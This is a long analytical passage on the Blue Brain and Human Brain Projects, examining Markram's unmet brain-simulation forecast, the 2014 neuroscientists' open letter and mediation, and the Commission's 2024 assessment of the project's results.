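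The project's best reply to these criticisms is that nobody tuned the model to produce the match, which makes the match less likely to be an accident. The strength of that reply depends on which parts of the model produced the match. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute and his colleague Michael Buice examined this in a commentary that Cell published with the paper. On Frégnac's reading, they showed that much of the fine detail was probably irrelevant to some of the main results. Some of the settings that control how excitable the network is came from simple formulas fitted to experiments rather than from the detailed reconstruction.

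Koch and Buice also proposed a test, which Koch (2015) calls a "Biological Imitation Game". Alan Turing had suggested judging whether a machine thinks by whether a questioner can tell it from a person. In the biological version, a trained observer tries to tell recordings of real tissue from recordings of the simulation. If the observer cannot, the model is good enough for that kind of measurement. Modellers can also use the game to decide when to stop adding detail, because a new mechanism belongs in the model only if an observer could detect its effect.

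This would have been much better than asking whether the activity looks right, because the model can fail. But a pass is evidence only about the measurements the observer sees. Frégnac gives the example of a neuron silenced by strong inhibition. In a record of spikes it looks the same as a neuron at rest, though the two would respond differently to the next input. The Blue Brain Project later put a narrow version of the game online, *The Real Neuron Challenge*, in which visitors try to tell computer-generated neurons from real ones by shape alone. The project says the game shows how hard this is, but that is evidence only about the neurons' shapes.

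A behavioural test would have been more demanding. The project's robotics group tried to connect the simulated cortex to a virtual mouse that could find its way through a maze, and Hutton reports that progress was slow. By 2019 the project had a model of a mouse's entire neocortex, with 10 million neurons, but the model had no body and showed no behaviour.

### What the project produced

Alain Destexhe is a computational neuroscientist and a founding member of the Human Brain Project, the European programme that grew out of Markram's vision. He gives the fullest defence of building brains from the bottom up in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (Destexhe, 2021). He compares the approach to statistical physics, which uses the interactions of molecules to explain why matter is solid or liquid. Neuroscientists have used the same strategy to explain decision-making,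 illusions and the difference between sleep and waking. He is right that the approach can work even when parts are missing. But the successes he cites come from networks of simplified neurons, so they support bottom-up modelling in general more than they support Blue Brain's level of detail. He also confirms that simulating the human brain cell by cell was a stated goal of Blue Brain.

The paper itself contains a better argument for detail. A model that has to fit everything together can expose conflicts between measurements that separate experiments might never reveal. Earlier estimates put the density of neurons in rat cortex at 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre. When the team tried to assemble a whole circuit, these densities were too low to account for the number of synapses. The researchers made a new count in six animals and found about 109,000.

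Unlike IBM, the project opened a public website with its data and models on the day the *Cell* paper appeared, as Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues (2015) describe in *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal*. The study *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* joined seven copies of the circuit to imitate a technique for filming activity across the cortex. The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists more than a million recordings of potassium channels and an atlas of cells in 737 regions of the mouse brain. Despite her objections, Marder cites the work on potassium channels as worth celebrating, and Bernard counts the curated data as one clear result.

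### From a human brain to a mouse's

On 22 July 2019, exactly ten years after the talk, The Atlantic published *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*. The science journalist Ed Yong reported in it that the simulated human brain did not exist. Markram told Yong (2019) that he had never intended the simulation to do much, and that it was meant as a test bed where scientists could try out hypotheses without experimenting on animals. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay replied that this was circular, because researchers would need very advanced ideas about the brain to build the simulation that was supposed to test those ideas.

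Markram had been redescribing the goal for years. He told *Science* in 2011 that the project was not just building a model. The summary of Markram (2012) kept the date but added the word "may".

| Year | Stated goal | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A detailed, realistic model of the human brain within ten years | Markram's TED talk |
| 2011 | "A facility to build brain models" | Frégnac |
| 2012 | By 2020, digital brains that "may" represent one cell or even the whole brain | Markram |
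| 2019 | A test bed for hypotheses | Yong |
| 2021 | An end-point in 2050 | Frégnac |
| 2024 | Software to rebuild model mouse brains, and parts of rat and human brains | Blue Brain Project |

The project closed at the end of 2024. EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024) called it "nearly two decades of pioneering work" to establish simulation as a complement to experiment and theory. The project announced on its website that its "mission was completed" because it had developed the main algorithms for building "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain". An independent foundation was to offer the software to other researchers as virtual laboratories from 2025.

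By its own final count, the project had modelled 70 million neurons, about one for every 1,200 in a human brain. That is far more than 31,000, but it is the size of a mouse's brain. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* is more careful than the closing announcement, explaining that the models capture average information, are not exact copies of any particular brain, and use simplified versions of less well-known regions. The project therefore completed a different mission from the one Markram had announced in Oxford, and the validation problem leaves open whether its models are "biologically faithful".

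### Why so few people checked the date

Hutton reports that the Swiss government, which paid for the project, had outside experts audit it year after year. One of them was Koch, who told Hutton that Markram was a fantastic scientist who also made public statements that were "just ridiculous". Koch later reviewed the project for the government, which renewed its funding. His positions are compatible, since a project can deserve money even if its leader's forecast is absurd. But a favourable review of the project's work does not test the date Markram gave on stage.

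Checking progress toward the ten-year deadline would have required milestones, which Seung said were "completely missing". Frégnac contrasts this with the moon landing, where everyone knew that success meant bringing the astronauts back alive. Markram never defined what would count as having built a brain, so an auditor in 2014 could not have said whether the project was halfway there.

Frégnac argues that a ten-year forecast also protects the person who makes it. Ten years is soon enough to create urgency and persuade funders that they will live to see the result, but long enough that an unexpected technology might make the goal achievable. If the project falls short, its leaders can say that they needed more time or that the money never came, much as Muller did. By then the funder has spent so much that it has its own reasons to call the project a success, and Frégnac says some of the European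 officials who oversaw Markram's next project saw it that way. His argument fits what happened in Switzerland, where the project ended with an announcement of success, though it does not show that Markram chose ten years for these reasons. Late in the film, Markram and his colleagues discuss whether to name 2030 or 2050, and one of them suggests 2040 as "a good compromise for everybody".

The sociologist Jur Koksma studied what Markram said in public and in scientific papers, and called it a "neuromyth". Frégnac explains that the word means a story about origins and ultimate truths that justifies a new way of doing science, and isn't necessarily an insult. People judge such a story by whether it inspires them, and Blue Brain's images were inspiring. Marder compared the Barcelona talk to an evangelical prayer meeting. Hutton believed in the project most after seeing its latest visuals. One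 of the artists showed him how the team had coloured a simulated neuron to look like a stained cell under a microscope, and said that the dark brown "tricks people into believing in this image".

So it was Hutton, 22 when he began, who kept returning to ask how close the project was. Frégnac faults the film for showing one observer's view and little of the science, and Destexhe says it oversimplifies the project's relation to the Human Brain Project. Both criticisms are fair, but the film recorded what people at Blue Brain expected, before anyone could revise those expectations in hindsight.

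Specialists had publicly doubted the forecast from early on. Haim Sompolinsky told the New York Times that reverse-engineering the human brain in a decade was "a fantasy", and Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense* repeated the comment. These were individual opinions, and Markram could attribute them to resistance to a new kind of science. Mainen thought most neuroscientists would have left Markram alone as long as there was money for other projects. They organised only after the European Commission promised Markram's next project a billion euros.

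## The 2014 open letter against the Human Brain Project

In 2009 the European Commission's directorate for digital technology began to plan "flagship" research projects worth about €1 billion each over ten years, because it feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing. Six candidates reached the final of the competition for this funding. *FLAG ERA JTC 2017 HBP* (2016), a set of slides from the Human Brain Project (HBP), lists among them plans for robot companions and computerised medicine, as well as Markram's HBP. In January 2013 the Commission chose the HBP and a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

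In a 2014 open letter, 154 neuroscientists threatened to boycott the Human Brain Project, and by the following spring the project's three-man executive committee no longer existed. But the letter does not mention simulation or Markram's ten-year promise.

### How the project won

A jury of 25 experts picked the two winners. Stefan Theil reported in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* that at least one juror was a neuroscientist and the rest came from other fields. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision, to spare them "repercussions". According to BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, Markram answered complaints about the secret jury by saying his project "could not have been more rigorously reviewed". Nobody outside the Commission could check that, and a jury with so few neuroscientists was badly placed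 to judge whether anyone could simulate a brain.

The contest also rewarded bold promises. Christoph Ebell, who later became the HBP's executive director, told Theil that someone in a meeting would ask for a more exciting write-up. "Then you start promising more, and everyone starts repeating it", he said, and he counted the scientists among them.

The project's official descriptions in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, became more modest after the HBP won the contest. The description from the contest stage lists what the HBP would need, including a supercomputing facility more powerful than any before, and adds "This is all possible". It promises "ever more realistic models" of the brain, a revolution in computing and a new ability to cure brain disease. The description of the first funded phase promises first versions of six computing platforms and a community of users,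 and says the project aims "ultimately" to emulate the brain's computational capabilities. Neither description gives a date for a complete simulated brain, so Markram's public forecast went further than both.

Yves Frégnac, who took part in that first phase, confirms the change in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023). He writes that the document Markram and EPFL signed with the Commission was "quite different" from the one they had entered in the contest. It put more weight on databases and supercomputers and less on brain science. He thinks they made the changes mostly to suit the Commission's information-technology officials, who controlled the money, and to reduce pressure from opponents of animal experiments. In his 2021 commentary, Frégnac dated the shift towards computing to the last stage of the contest and attributed it to Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier.

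### A doubt that participants kept to themselves

Frégnac also writes that most participants were convinced from the start that a full simulation of the human brain was unlikely within ten years. He adds that in a "blue-sky" project, most of them probably did not think they had to deliver what they had promised. This is one participant's recollection, published after the project ended, and nobody polled the others at the time.

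Earlier evidence supports him, though. In September 2014, Frégnac and Laurent wrote in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that they and other neuroscientists had joined the project despite disagreeing with "certain promises used to sell it". Haim Sompolinsky, who in the New York Times called the ten-year goal a fantasy, co-authored *Introducing the Human Brain Project*, the paper by Markram, Meier and colleagues that presented the project to other scientists. Even Markram told *Science* in 2011 that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. He compared it to a telescope on which scientists would book half a day to test a hypothesis.

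The doubt was known, but few participants pressed it in public. Money was one reason. Frégnac and Laurent say such an opportunity seemed unlikely to arise again. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who joined the project and later left, gave another reason in *What's wrong with the Human Brain Project?*, an interview with the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2014). He said that he and others had taken the hype for acceptable salesmanship that would subside, and had been "quite naive in retrospect". He also described taking grant money "almost however you can get it" as a rampant problem in science.

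The participants who knew most about the gap between the project's promises and the evidence had the least to gain from pointing it out. Attacking the forecast would have put their own funding and their colleagues' at risk. If they stayed quiet, they could still hope to do useful work under the project's name.

### From the first departures to the letter

The project first split openly in 2011, while participants were writing its roadmap. After a conflict between Markram and the theoreticians, Germany's Bernstein centres and the Gatsby unit in London withdrew. Both specialise in the theory of how networks of neurons compute, so the project lost many of the people best able to say what a simulation should test.

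The HBP started in October 2013 with €54 million for its first phase, and within months its leaders began planning the second. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reports that at the end of May 2014 the executive board (Markram, Meier and the neurologist Richard Frackowiak) decided to cut several parts of the project, including the branch on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain makes decisions and controls emotion. The branch's head, Stanislas Dehaene, who had won the Brain Prize that year, withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. He complained of "gobbledegook" and said there had been no need to rewrite the project so soon. According to Frégnac and Laurent, all 18 of the branch's principal investigators resigned.

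Mainen told Neuroskeptic that critics had first tried internal channels, including the project's advisory boards, with "very minor effects". He and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva then organised a public letter. They collected the first 150 signatures in about three days and sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) on 7 July. The original signatories included Sompolinsky, Gilles Laurent, and Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize that autumn. Dehaene did not sign.

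The number of signatories passed 500 within three days. Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported that over 700 scientists and students had signed by 24 July, and the total eventually exceeded 800. The first 154 names are better evidence of expert opinion than the later totals, because the organisers had recruited mainly senior researchers at the start.

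### The demands and the boycott

The letter describes the HBP as "not on course" and its approach as overly narrow. Most of it concerns a review that the Commission had already scheduled. *Human European Brain Project* (castano, 2014), a blog post, reproduces the full list of demands. The signatories wanted reviewers who had no part in the project, held a range of views about neuroscience and disclosed their names. They wanted the reviewers' recommendations to be public and binding, including those on each subproject's share of the money. They also wanted at least one reviewer to continue helping to steer the project, without taking any of its funding. If the Commission could not arrange this, they wanted it to give the money to individual scientists through ordinary competitive grants.

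If the Commission refused that too, the signatories would not apply for "partnering projects". This threat had force because the Commission planned to pay about €50 million a year for the core project and expected partnering projects to bring in another €50 million, mostly from national governments. A laboratory that wanted to become a partner first had to win a grant from its own country's funding agency and then apply to the HBP, whose managers would select partners on their own terms and would presumably expect data in return.

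The project therefore needed the cooperation of the scientists who were now threatening to boycott it. Frégnac and Laurent called the partners' half of the budget "entirely hypothetical" and warned that a boycott could leave the planned databases empty.

The same arrangement shows that the stated size of the award was also inflated. On the day of the letter, Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reported that the Commission had committed an estimated €1.19 billion. In slides for its funders a year later, the Human Brain Project (2015) listed past and planned Commission grants that add up to €481 million.

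### How the leaders replied

Markram's best-known reply was that people had opposed the Human Genome Project too. In Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), he said that biologists had feared the genome project would take money from other experiments, and that molecular biologists were now the best-funded scientists in the world. He also mentioned the physicists who had rejected Einstein's theory of relativity.

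Critics of the HBP and of the Human Genome Project had the same fear about money, and the genome project's critics turned out to be wrong. The comparison is fair to that extent, but it is no evidence that the HBP would work, because bad projects meet opposition too and people tend to remember the rebellions that failed. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out a more important difference, which is that the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical obstacles. Anyone could count how many of the three billion letters of human DNA the teams had read, while the HBP, like Blue Brain, had no such measure of progress. Frégnac and Laurent made a similar objection to Frackowiak's description of the HBP as "a CERN for the brain". Physicists built CERN's shared instruments to collect new data and test precise hypotheses, and the HBP had neither the instruments nor the hypotheses.

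Markram also told the BBC that the HBP was "a computing project" and that its money "doesn't even come from neuroscience". Robert Madelin, the Commission official responsible, confirmed that the core funding did not come from the budgets for the European Research Council or health research. But Markram's reply left out the half of the funding that partners were to provide, which Mainen pointed out would come mainly from national science budgets. Mainen called the reply "sleight of hand" because the leaders had promoted the project to the public as a way to understand the brain.

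In its official response, quoted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the HBP said that its members were "saddened" and that the project was "not a funding mechanism". Yet Markram told Science|Business that an open call for new members had drawn 400 proposals, of which about 5% succeeded, and he suggested that some protesters had found rejection hard to accept. That may be true of some signatories, but it does not fit the people at the centre of the dispute, since Mainen had been a member and Dehaene's group gave up places it already had.

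Markram told the BBC that the cognitive branch's projects "are still there, their leader is there". This could be true only of the phase then under way, because their leader, Dehaene, had already withdrawn from the next one. Markram dismissed the charge of poor transparency as "entirely groundless", but he conceded that the signatories had "some valid concerns" and accepted his advisory boards' proposal to elect the executive committee for limited terms.

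### Two reviews in one month

The Commission at first defended the project's right to set its own scope. Madelin wrote on 18 July that he was "pretty confident" of a satisfactory outcome within months. In September, the experts assessing the HBP's plan for its second phase recommended that the project return to its original objectives, as Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014) reported.

In October the HBP's board of directors, which had a new president, Philippe Gillet, asked Wolfgang Marquardt to mediate. Some accounts credit the Commission with the idea, but the HBP's slides attribute the decision to the board. Swissinfo reported that Marquardt was to examine how the project was run and find a "new balanced scientific focus".

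He headed the Jülich Research Centre, an HBP partner that housed one of the project's supercomputers and later took over its scientific leadership from EPFL. His committee had 27 members, and Seed Daily reported that they worked in two groups and came from both inside and outside the project. One member, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the letter, and another, Andreas Herz, had helped to build the Bernstein network. The process was more a negotiation between the parties, with experts on both sides, than an independent inquiry. Even so, 25 of the 27 members agreed with the critics on almost every point. Theil mentions the two dissenters but does not give their names or reasons.

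The committee's 53-page report, published in March 2015, criticised the HBP for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, which had led to a "loss of scientific credibility". According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), the mediators wanted the project to break its simulation into smaller, better-defined problems. They also wanted cognitive neuroscience restored to the project. Pesquisa FAPESP quotes a passage in which they argue that leaving it out would undermine the project's own goal of validating its simulations. This is a scientific argument as well as a plea for colleagues, because claims about brain function have to be tested against behaviour.

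The findings on management were harsher. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board that distributed the money, some of which went to their own projects. Markram also belonged to every advisory board, so he reported to bodies he sat on. Dayan said he could not remember a project of this size that was so badly run.

The Commission had published the results of its own annual review a few days earlier. It again did not name the reviewers, although the letter's signatories had asked it to. *Human Brain Project review panel recommends reforms* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reported that the reviewers gave general advice and left the details to the mediators. The reviewers asked for fair and transparent decisions and, according to Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, also warned against unrealistic expectations.

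| | Mediation | Commission's review |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | The HBP's board of directors | The project's main funder |
| Who carried it out | 27 scientists, including critics and members of the project | Experts whose names the Commission withheld |
| On the goals | Divide the simulation into defined problems; restore cognitive neuroscience | Base public messages on concrete expectations |
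| On management | Specific conflicts of interest, with Markram named | General advice on fairness and transparency |
| Overall verdict | The critics were right on almost every point | Positive, according to the HBP |

Both reviews found that the project had promised too much. The HBP could still describe the Commission's review to its funders as a good report on its first year, but it could hardly have said the same of the mediators' report. The mediators' report was more critical even though the project itself had paid for it, probably because the project had let its opponents take part.

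### What changed

On 26 February 2015, before the mediators' report was public, the board voted to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*. A board of 22 members took over. In March the directors adopted the mediators' recommendations and set up a group to redesign the project's management, with advice from the heads of bodies such as CERN and the European Space Agency. Every research group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for money every two years. Markram lost his executive position, and the project's managers ordered him not to speak to the press.

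The HBP also brought back cognitive neuroscience. It held an open call and chose four projects worth €8 million in total, about 9% of the €89 million the Commission planned to provide for the next two years.

The Commission did not move the money to individual grants or name the members of the 2013 jury, and EPFL remained the coordinator. In *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, Mainen told Science|Business that it was unclear what effect the management changes would have in practice, or whether the project would carry out the mediators' wider scientific recommendations. Disputes over management also continued. When Ebell resigned in 2018, a joint statement with EPFL cited differences of opinion on governance and strategy (quoted in BioCentury's *Management tracks*, 2018).

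The HBP also kept its emphasis on computing, which Frégnac says the mediation endorsed. Six months after the mediators' report, the project's slides for its funders described it as a research infrastructure and still listed a "working simulation of the brain" among the things it would develop, though no longer with a date.

### What the dispute was about

There is good evidence that the letter was mainly about money and control. Its demands concern reviewers, budgets and committees. It came after the executive board had removed a group of neuroscientists and shortly before the Commission decided on the next round of funding. No simulation had failed and no deadline had passed in the meantime, and specialists had doubted the forecast for years. The signatories' preferred remedy, more grants for individual scientists, would have benefited many of them. Meier, who led the HBP's computing section,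 told Nature that his side of the project was content.

Signatories' comments outside the letter support the other reading. Mainen told Scientific American, in *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, that the HBP had no realistic plan for understanding brain function, "contrary to how it was sold". Ray Dolan of University College London complained of "PR fluff". Mainen also explained that the letter was so cautious because it was hard to find a statement that scientists with very different views could all sign. A letter about the science of simulation would have divided them, but almost all could agree that the project was badly run.

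The graphene flagship won the same contest as the HBP and the same nominal sum but caused little controversy, so envy of a large grant cannot fully explain the opposition to the HBP. However, the graphene project also differed from the HBP in that its leaders shared power among the subprojects and its goal was to turn a known material into products. The effect of good management therefore cannot be separated from the effect of a realistic goal in this comparison.

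On balance, the letter's signatories won a dispute over control and, in doing so, exposed the inflated claim. Most of the people involved already knew that the forecast was not credible. The protest gave them a reason to say so to reporters, and the mediators then recorded the complaint about unrealistic expectations in an official document. If the executive board had kept the cognitive branch in 2014, many of the doubters would probably have continued working for the project.

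## How the Human Brain Project was judged at its end

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. That November, Yves Frégnac called its results "disappointing when considering the massive funding". A year after the project ended, the European Commission published a strongly positive assessment. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) credited the project with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience" and a transformative impact on several fields.

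The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests. Pipa and colleagues list many shortcomings, and both they and Frégnac praise several of the same products. The accounts disagree mainly about which goal the project should have met.

### The Commission's assessment

The Commission's digital directorate, which had paid for the project, appointed a panel of five. The members were Gordon Pipa (neuroinformatics, Osnabrück), Fiona Newell (experimental psychology, Dublin), Hilleke Hulshoff Pol (neuroscience, Utrecht), Michela Chiappalone (bioengineering, Genoa) and Aureli Soria-Frisch, director of neuroscience at Starlab, a company in Barcelona. The Commission had withheld the names of the jury in 2013 and the reviewers in 2015. By naming this panel, it met one of the demands in the 2014 open letter.

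The report's appendix describes the five as external and independent, and also states that they had taken part in the HBP's periodic reviews for some or all of its ten years. They were therefore partly judging how the project had responded to their own advice. They worked by consensus, with help from Commission officials. Their evidence was the project's final report, brochures and activity reports, earlier reviews, policy documents and interviews with people inside the consortium. The three interviewees they name all held senior roles in the project or built its technology. The appendix mentions no interviews with outside users or scientists who had left the project, and no tests of the software.

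This doesn't make the findings wrong, but most of the evidence came from the project itself. The headline figures need some qualification:

| Figure in the assessment | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Over 3,000 publications | About 2,250 were journal articles |
| 9 of 15 performance indicators exceeded | The project set the indicators, and the panel does not give results for the other six |
| 8,475 EBRAINS users at 1,491 institutions | The count may include project members and people who logged in once |
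| 12 patents granted | They cover nine inventions, some patented in several places |
| 12 start-up companies | One is based in the United States |

CORDIS lists 3,137 publications. That is a large output, but it doesn't show whether the project met any particular goal. Most of the indicators that the project exceeded measured how many institutions used or contributed to EBRAINS, its online research platform. The panel's summary describes the 8,475 people as "returning users", but a later chapter states that the figures do not distinguish one-time logins from repeat use and that the number of users outside the consortium is unknown.

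The chapters also contain other criticisms that the summary omits. The panel found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", and the robotics work lacked an overall strategy. Few people used a platform built for sharing patient data. Early research on cognition produced "no major breakthroughs", and the whole-brain models still "lack the capacity to represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition". The web page for the report, the European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), quotes four passages of praise from the summary and no criticism.

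Sumner and colleagues found that university press releases often made stronger claims than the papers they described. The same thing happened here within one document, where the foreword by Roberto Viola, the head of the directorate, made the strongest claims. He wrote that the project "pioneered early and accurate diagnosis" of brain conditions, along with personalised treatment strategies for "neurodegenerative diseases such as epilepsy". Epilepsy is not usually classed as a neurodegenerative disease, and the clinical trial of the project's epilepsy method had not reported its results. The panel wrote only that such models "may inform clinical practice in the near future".

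### Three versions of the goal

Henry Markram made the most specific public promise. As director of the HBP, he repeated his 2009 forecast, saying that the project could simulate the brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 article reprinted from Nature. By that standard the project failed. One of its detailed maps covers the CA1 region of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and contains about 5 million neurons, roughly 1/17,000 of the number in a human brain.

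The original grant proposal was more cautious. Its aim was to build an integrated computing infrastructure for brain research, "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project built the infrastructure but did not achieve the emulation, although the stated aim set no deadline for it and did not specify which capabilities a computer must match or how closely. Emulation was still part of the official objective for the 2016–2018 phase, after the mediation of 2015, according to CORDIS.

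Pipa and colleagues used a third version. They describe the project's specific objective as a federated infrastructure, which links computers and data at many sites, to help neuroscientists collect, share, analyse and model data. They quote the aim of emulating the brain in their history of the project but never assess whether the project met it. They do not mention the ten-year promise. They attribute the lasting split among neuroscientists partly to early "miscommunications, or misunderstandings".

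| Version of the goal | What would count as success | Result by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Markram's public promise | A working simulation of the whole human brain, cell by cell | Failed |
| The grant proposal | A shared infrastructure and, at some point, computers that emulate the brain's abilities | First part met, second part not met |
| The assessment's objective | A shared infrastructure that neuroscientists use | Met, though the amount of outside use is uncertain |

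The panel judged the project against an objective, infrastructure, that was in the proposal from the beginning. But it left out the second half of the proposal's aim, and so turned a mixed result into a clear success. The goals also became easier to meet over time. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the objectives of the final phase include definite products, an atlas and EBRAINS, but also to "increase capacity" for modelling the brain's activity at several scales, which almost any progress would satisfy.

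The HBP had a good reason to abandon its original goal. A paper the consortium published at the end, which Frégnac quotes, describes a full replica of the brain as "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use". But Frégnac says most participants had doubted the ten-year target from the start, and a final assessment should have made clear to future funders that the HBP had given it up.

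The consortium's paper distinguishes a replica from a "digital twin", a model of a particular person's brain built for a limited purpose. Frégnac objects that the public will take "twin" to mean a duplicate anyway. The HBP's leaders did not always discourage that reading. Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist on the project's board, told Nature in 2023 that "we have all the tools in hand to build a real digital brain twin".

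### What the project built

The Multilevel Human Brain Atlas is probably the project's clearest success. Researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies and located the borders between areas from how the cells were arranged. These borders differ between brains, so the researchers combined maps from several people to give the probability that a given spot belongs to a given area. The atlas contains more than 200 of these probability maps, which other scientists can link to data on nerve fibres, chemical receptors and gene activity. According to Scientific American, HBP scientists used it to identify six previously unknown regions of the prefrontal cortex. About 1,500 people a month used the atlas in 2024.

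The project also supported two neuromorphic computers, machines whose hardware imitates networks of neurons. SpiNNaker, developed in Manchester, uses large numbers of small digital processors and can simulate a network in real time, in steps of one millisecond. BrainScaleS, developed in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons and run about 10,000 times faster than real ones. HBP groups competed to simulate a small circuit of cortex in real time. SpiNNaker was the first to succeed, although supercomputers and graphics processors later matched it. A company in Dresden now sells the second version of SpiNNaker. Frégnac says that the technology has advanced remarkably but that the ideas behind it have hardly changed.

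It is harder to say how much of this the HBP caused. Both computers existed before the project, which mainly paid for software that opened them to outside users and for developing their successors. The Virtual Brain, the program behind the epilepsy models, dates from 2008. Many of the scientists also had other grants. Measuring the project's own effect would require an estimate of what the same groups would have achieved without it, and the panel offers none.

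EBRAINS puts the atlas, simulators, data sets and access to supercomputers on one website. John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative and so had no stake in the HBP's reputation, told Nature that it was a valuable tool. But in March 2023 the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep the platform running. It reopened the call in June after talks with the project, and awarded the money in January 2024 for work until 2026. The Commission had therefore already committed to funding the platform when the panel's favourable assessment of it appeared.

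The first progress report on that grant, CORDIS's *EBRAINS 2.0*, covers the period to June 2025. The team reports adding an atlas of the developing mouse brain and twelve ready-to-run models that span several scales. It also describes three demonstration projects: a robot arm that learns to grasp, a platform for studying inflammation in Parkinson's disease, and a virtual brain for locating seizures. These are concrete additions, but the report does not include the number of users, so the question raised by Pipa and colleagues, who had also advised the team to focus on making the tools easier to use, remains open. On ease of use, the team says it has written more than 100 user guides and is testing several new tools.

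### The epilepsy trial

The epilepsy models are the part of the HBP closest to medical use. Drugs fail to control seizures in about 30% of people with epilepsy, according to *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Surgeons can help many of these patients by removing the tissue that produces the seizures, but no single test can locate it.

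The Virtual Epileptic Patient, a model that Jirsa and colleagues developed, estimates where a patient's seizures start. The team first uses brain scans to divide the patient's brain into regions and map the connections between them. It then gives each region a set of equations that can produce seizure-like activity. Finally, a statistical method adjusts the model until it matches recordings of seizures from electrodes in the patient's brain. The regions that must be most excitable to produce the match are the likely source. The model represents each region by the average activity of a large population of cells, so it is very different from the cell-by-cell reconstruction that Markram promised.

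The team first tested the model on patients who had already had surgery. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reported that in patients whose seizures continued, an average of about 41% of the regions the model identified counted as false positives, a larger share than in other patients. The team attributed this to diseased regions that the surgeons had left in. This is plausible, but the surgeon and the model might also both fail in complicated cases. Researchers cannot tell from past records which explanation is right.

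A trial called EPINOV could provide much better evidence. It began in June 2019 and recruited 356 patients in France. According to Veeva's trial listing, *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*, the patients are randomly divided into two groups. Doctors can consult the model when planning surgery for one group but not for the other. If more patients in the first group become free of seizures, the model is probably the reason. But the doctors know which group each patient is in, which could affect how they treat and assess the patients.

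Pipa and colleagues expected results within months of finishing their report in July 2024, but these were not ready when Jirsa presented "first insights" at the EBRAINS Summit in 2025. EBRAINS's account of the session, *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, describes two patients but does not compare the trial's two groups. For one patient, the model predicted that removing less tissue could have stopped the seizures, but no surgeon tried the smaller operation.

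The organisers expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026 and the main analysis to follow. The company developing a commercial version said hospitals could not use it until after further clinical tests. EBRAINS nevertheless wrote that preliminary results "show how neurotechnology is beginning to transform epilepsy care". This claim is inflated, because only the comparison between the groups can show whether the model improves care. Zhao and colleagues at a hospital in China reviewed research published up to 2025, and in September 2026 they called such models "conceptually powerful" but still largely investigational.

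### Frégnac's account

Frégnac coordinated the biological side of several European research consortia for almost 15 years, then took part in the first phase of the HBP. He had criticised the project publicly since 2014. He writes that he did not use its platforms and was not evaluating its individual products. He thinks the Commission should have paid for more experiments on living brains and less computing, which would favour biologists like him. His judgement of the project's scientific value is therefore open to dispute, but his complaint about how the Commission evaluated it does not depend on that judgement.

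He argues that the HBP revised many of its objectives along the way and that the Commission often replaced the reviewers between phases, so nobody had a fixed set of criteria for following the project from start to finish. Each panel could check whether the project had done what its current contract required, but a goal dropped between contracts would never count as a failure.

The assessment is a partial answer to the second point, because the reviewers who wrote it had sat on earlier panels. But reviewers who approved the work at each stage may find it hard to conclude later that the whole was disappointing. A fixed set of criteria would have reduced both problems, since new reviewers could have applied it and outsiders could have checked the scores.

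Pipa and colleagues praise the HBP's "agile" management and its flexibility in "redefining goals", which they say let it respond to rapid changes in neuroscience and AI. This praise is partly justified, because the proposal did not mention AI, and ignoring AI for ten years would have been hard to defend by 2023. But the project could have changed its goals and still recorded each change, the reason for it, and the result under both the original goal and the new one. In 2015 the mediators had asked for concrete long-term objectives that the project could reach in the time available. The panel says the HBP "responded in full", but it does not list those objectives with a result for each.

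Frégnac also doubts that such performance indicators suit basic research, where a discovery may take years to publish and confirm. He would have liked an independent study of who worked with whom over the ten years, to test the claim that the project had created a new scientific community, but he knew of none. His impression was that the steadiest participants were close to the institutions that ran the project, first EPFL and then Jülich. Pipa and colleagues count the new community among the project's main achievements but cite no such study.

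Other scientists differed over what a large project should deliver. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left the HBP after signing the open letter, told Nature that he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. Timothy O'Leary of Cambridge, who was never a member of the HBP, thought the scientific communities it created were an enduring legacy. He also doubted it would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

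### The money, and the graphene project

Sources disagree about how much the European Union paid for the Human Brain Project. Pipa and colleagues report "EUR 607 million in EU funding". The Nature article gives €607 million as the project's total funding, with only €406 million coming from the EU.
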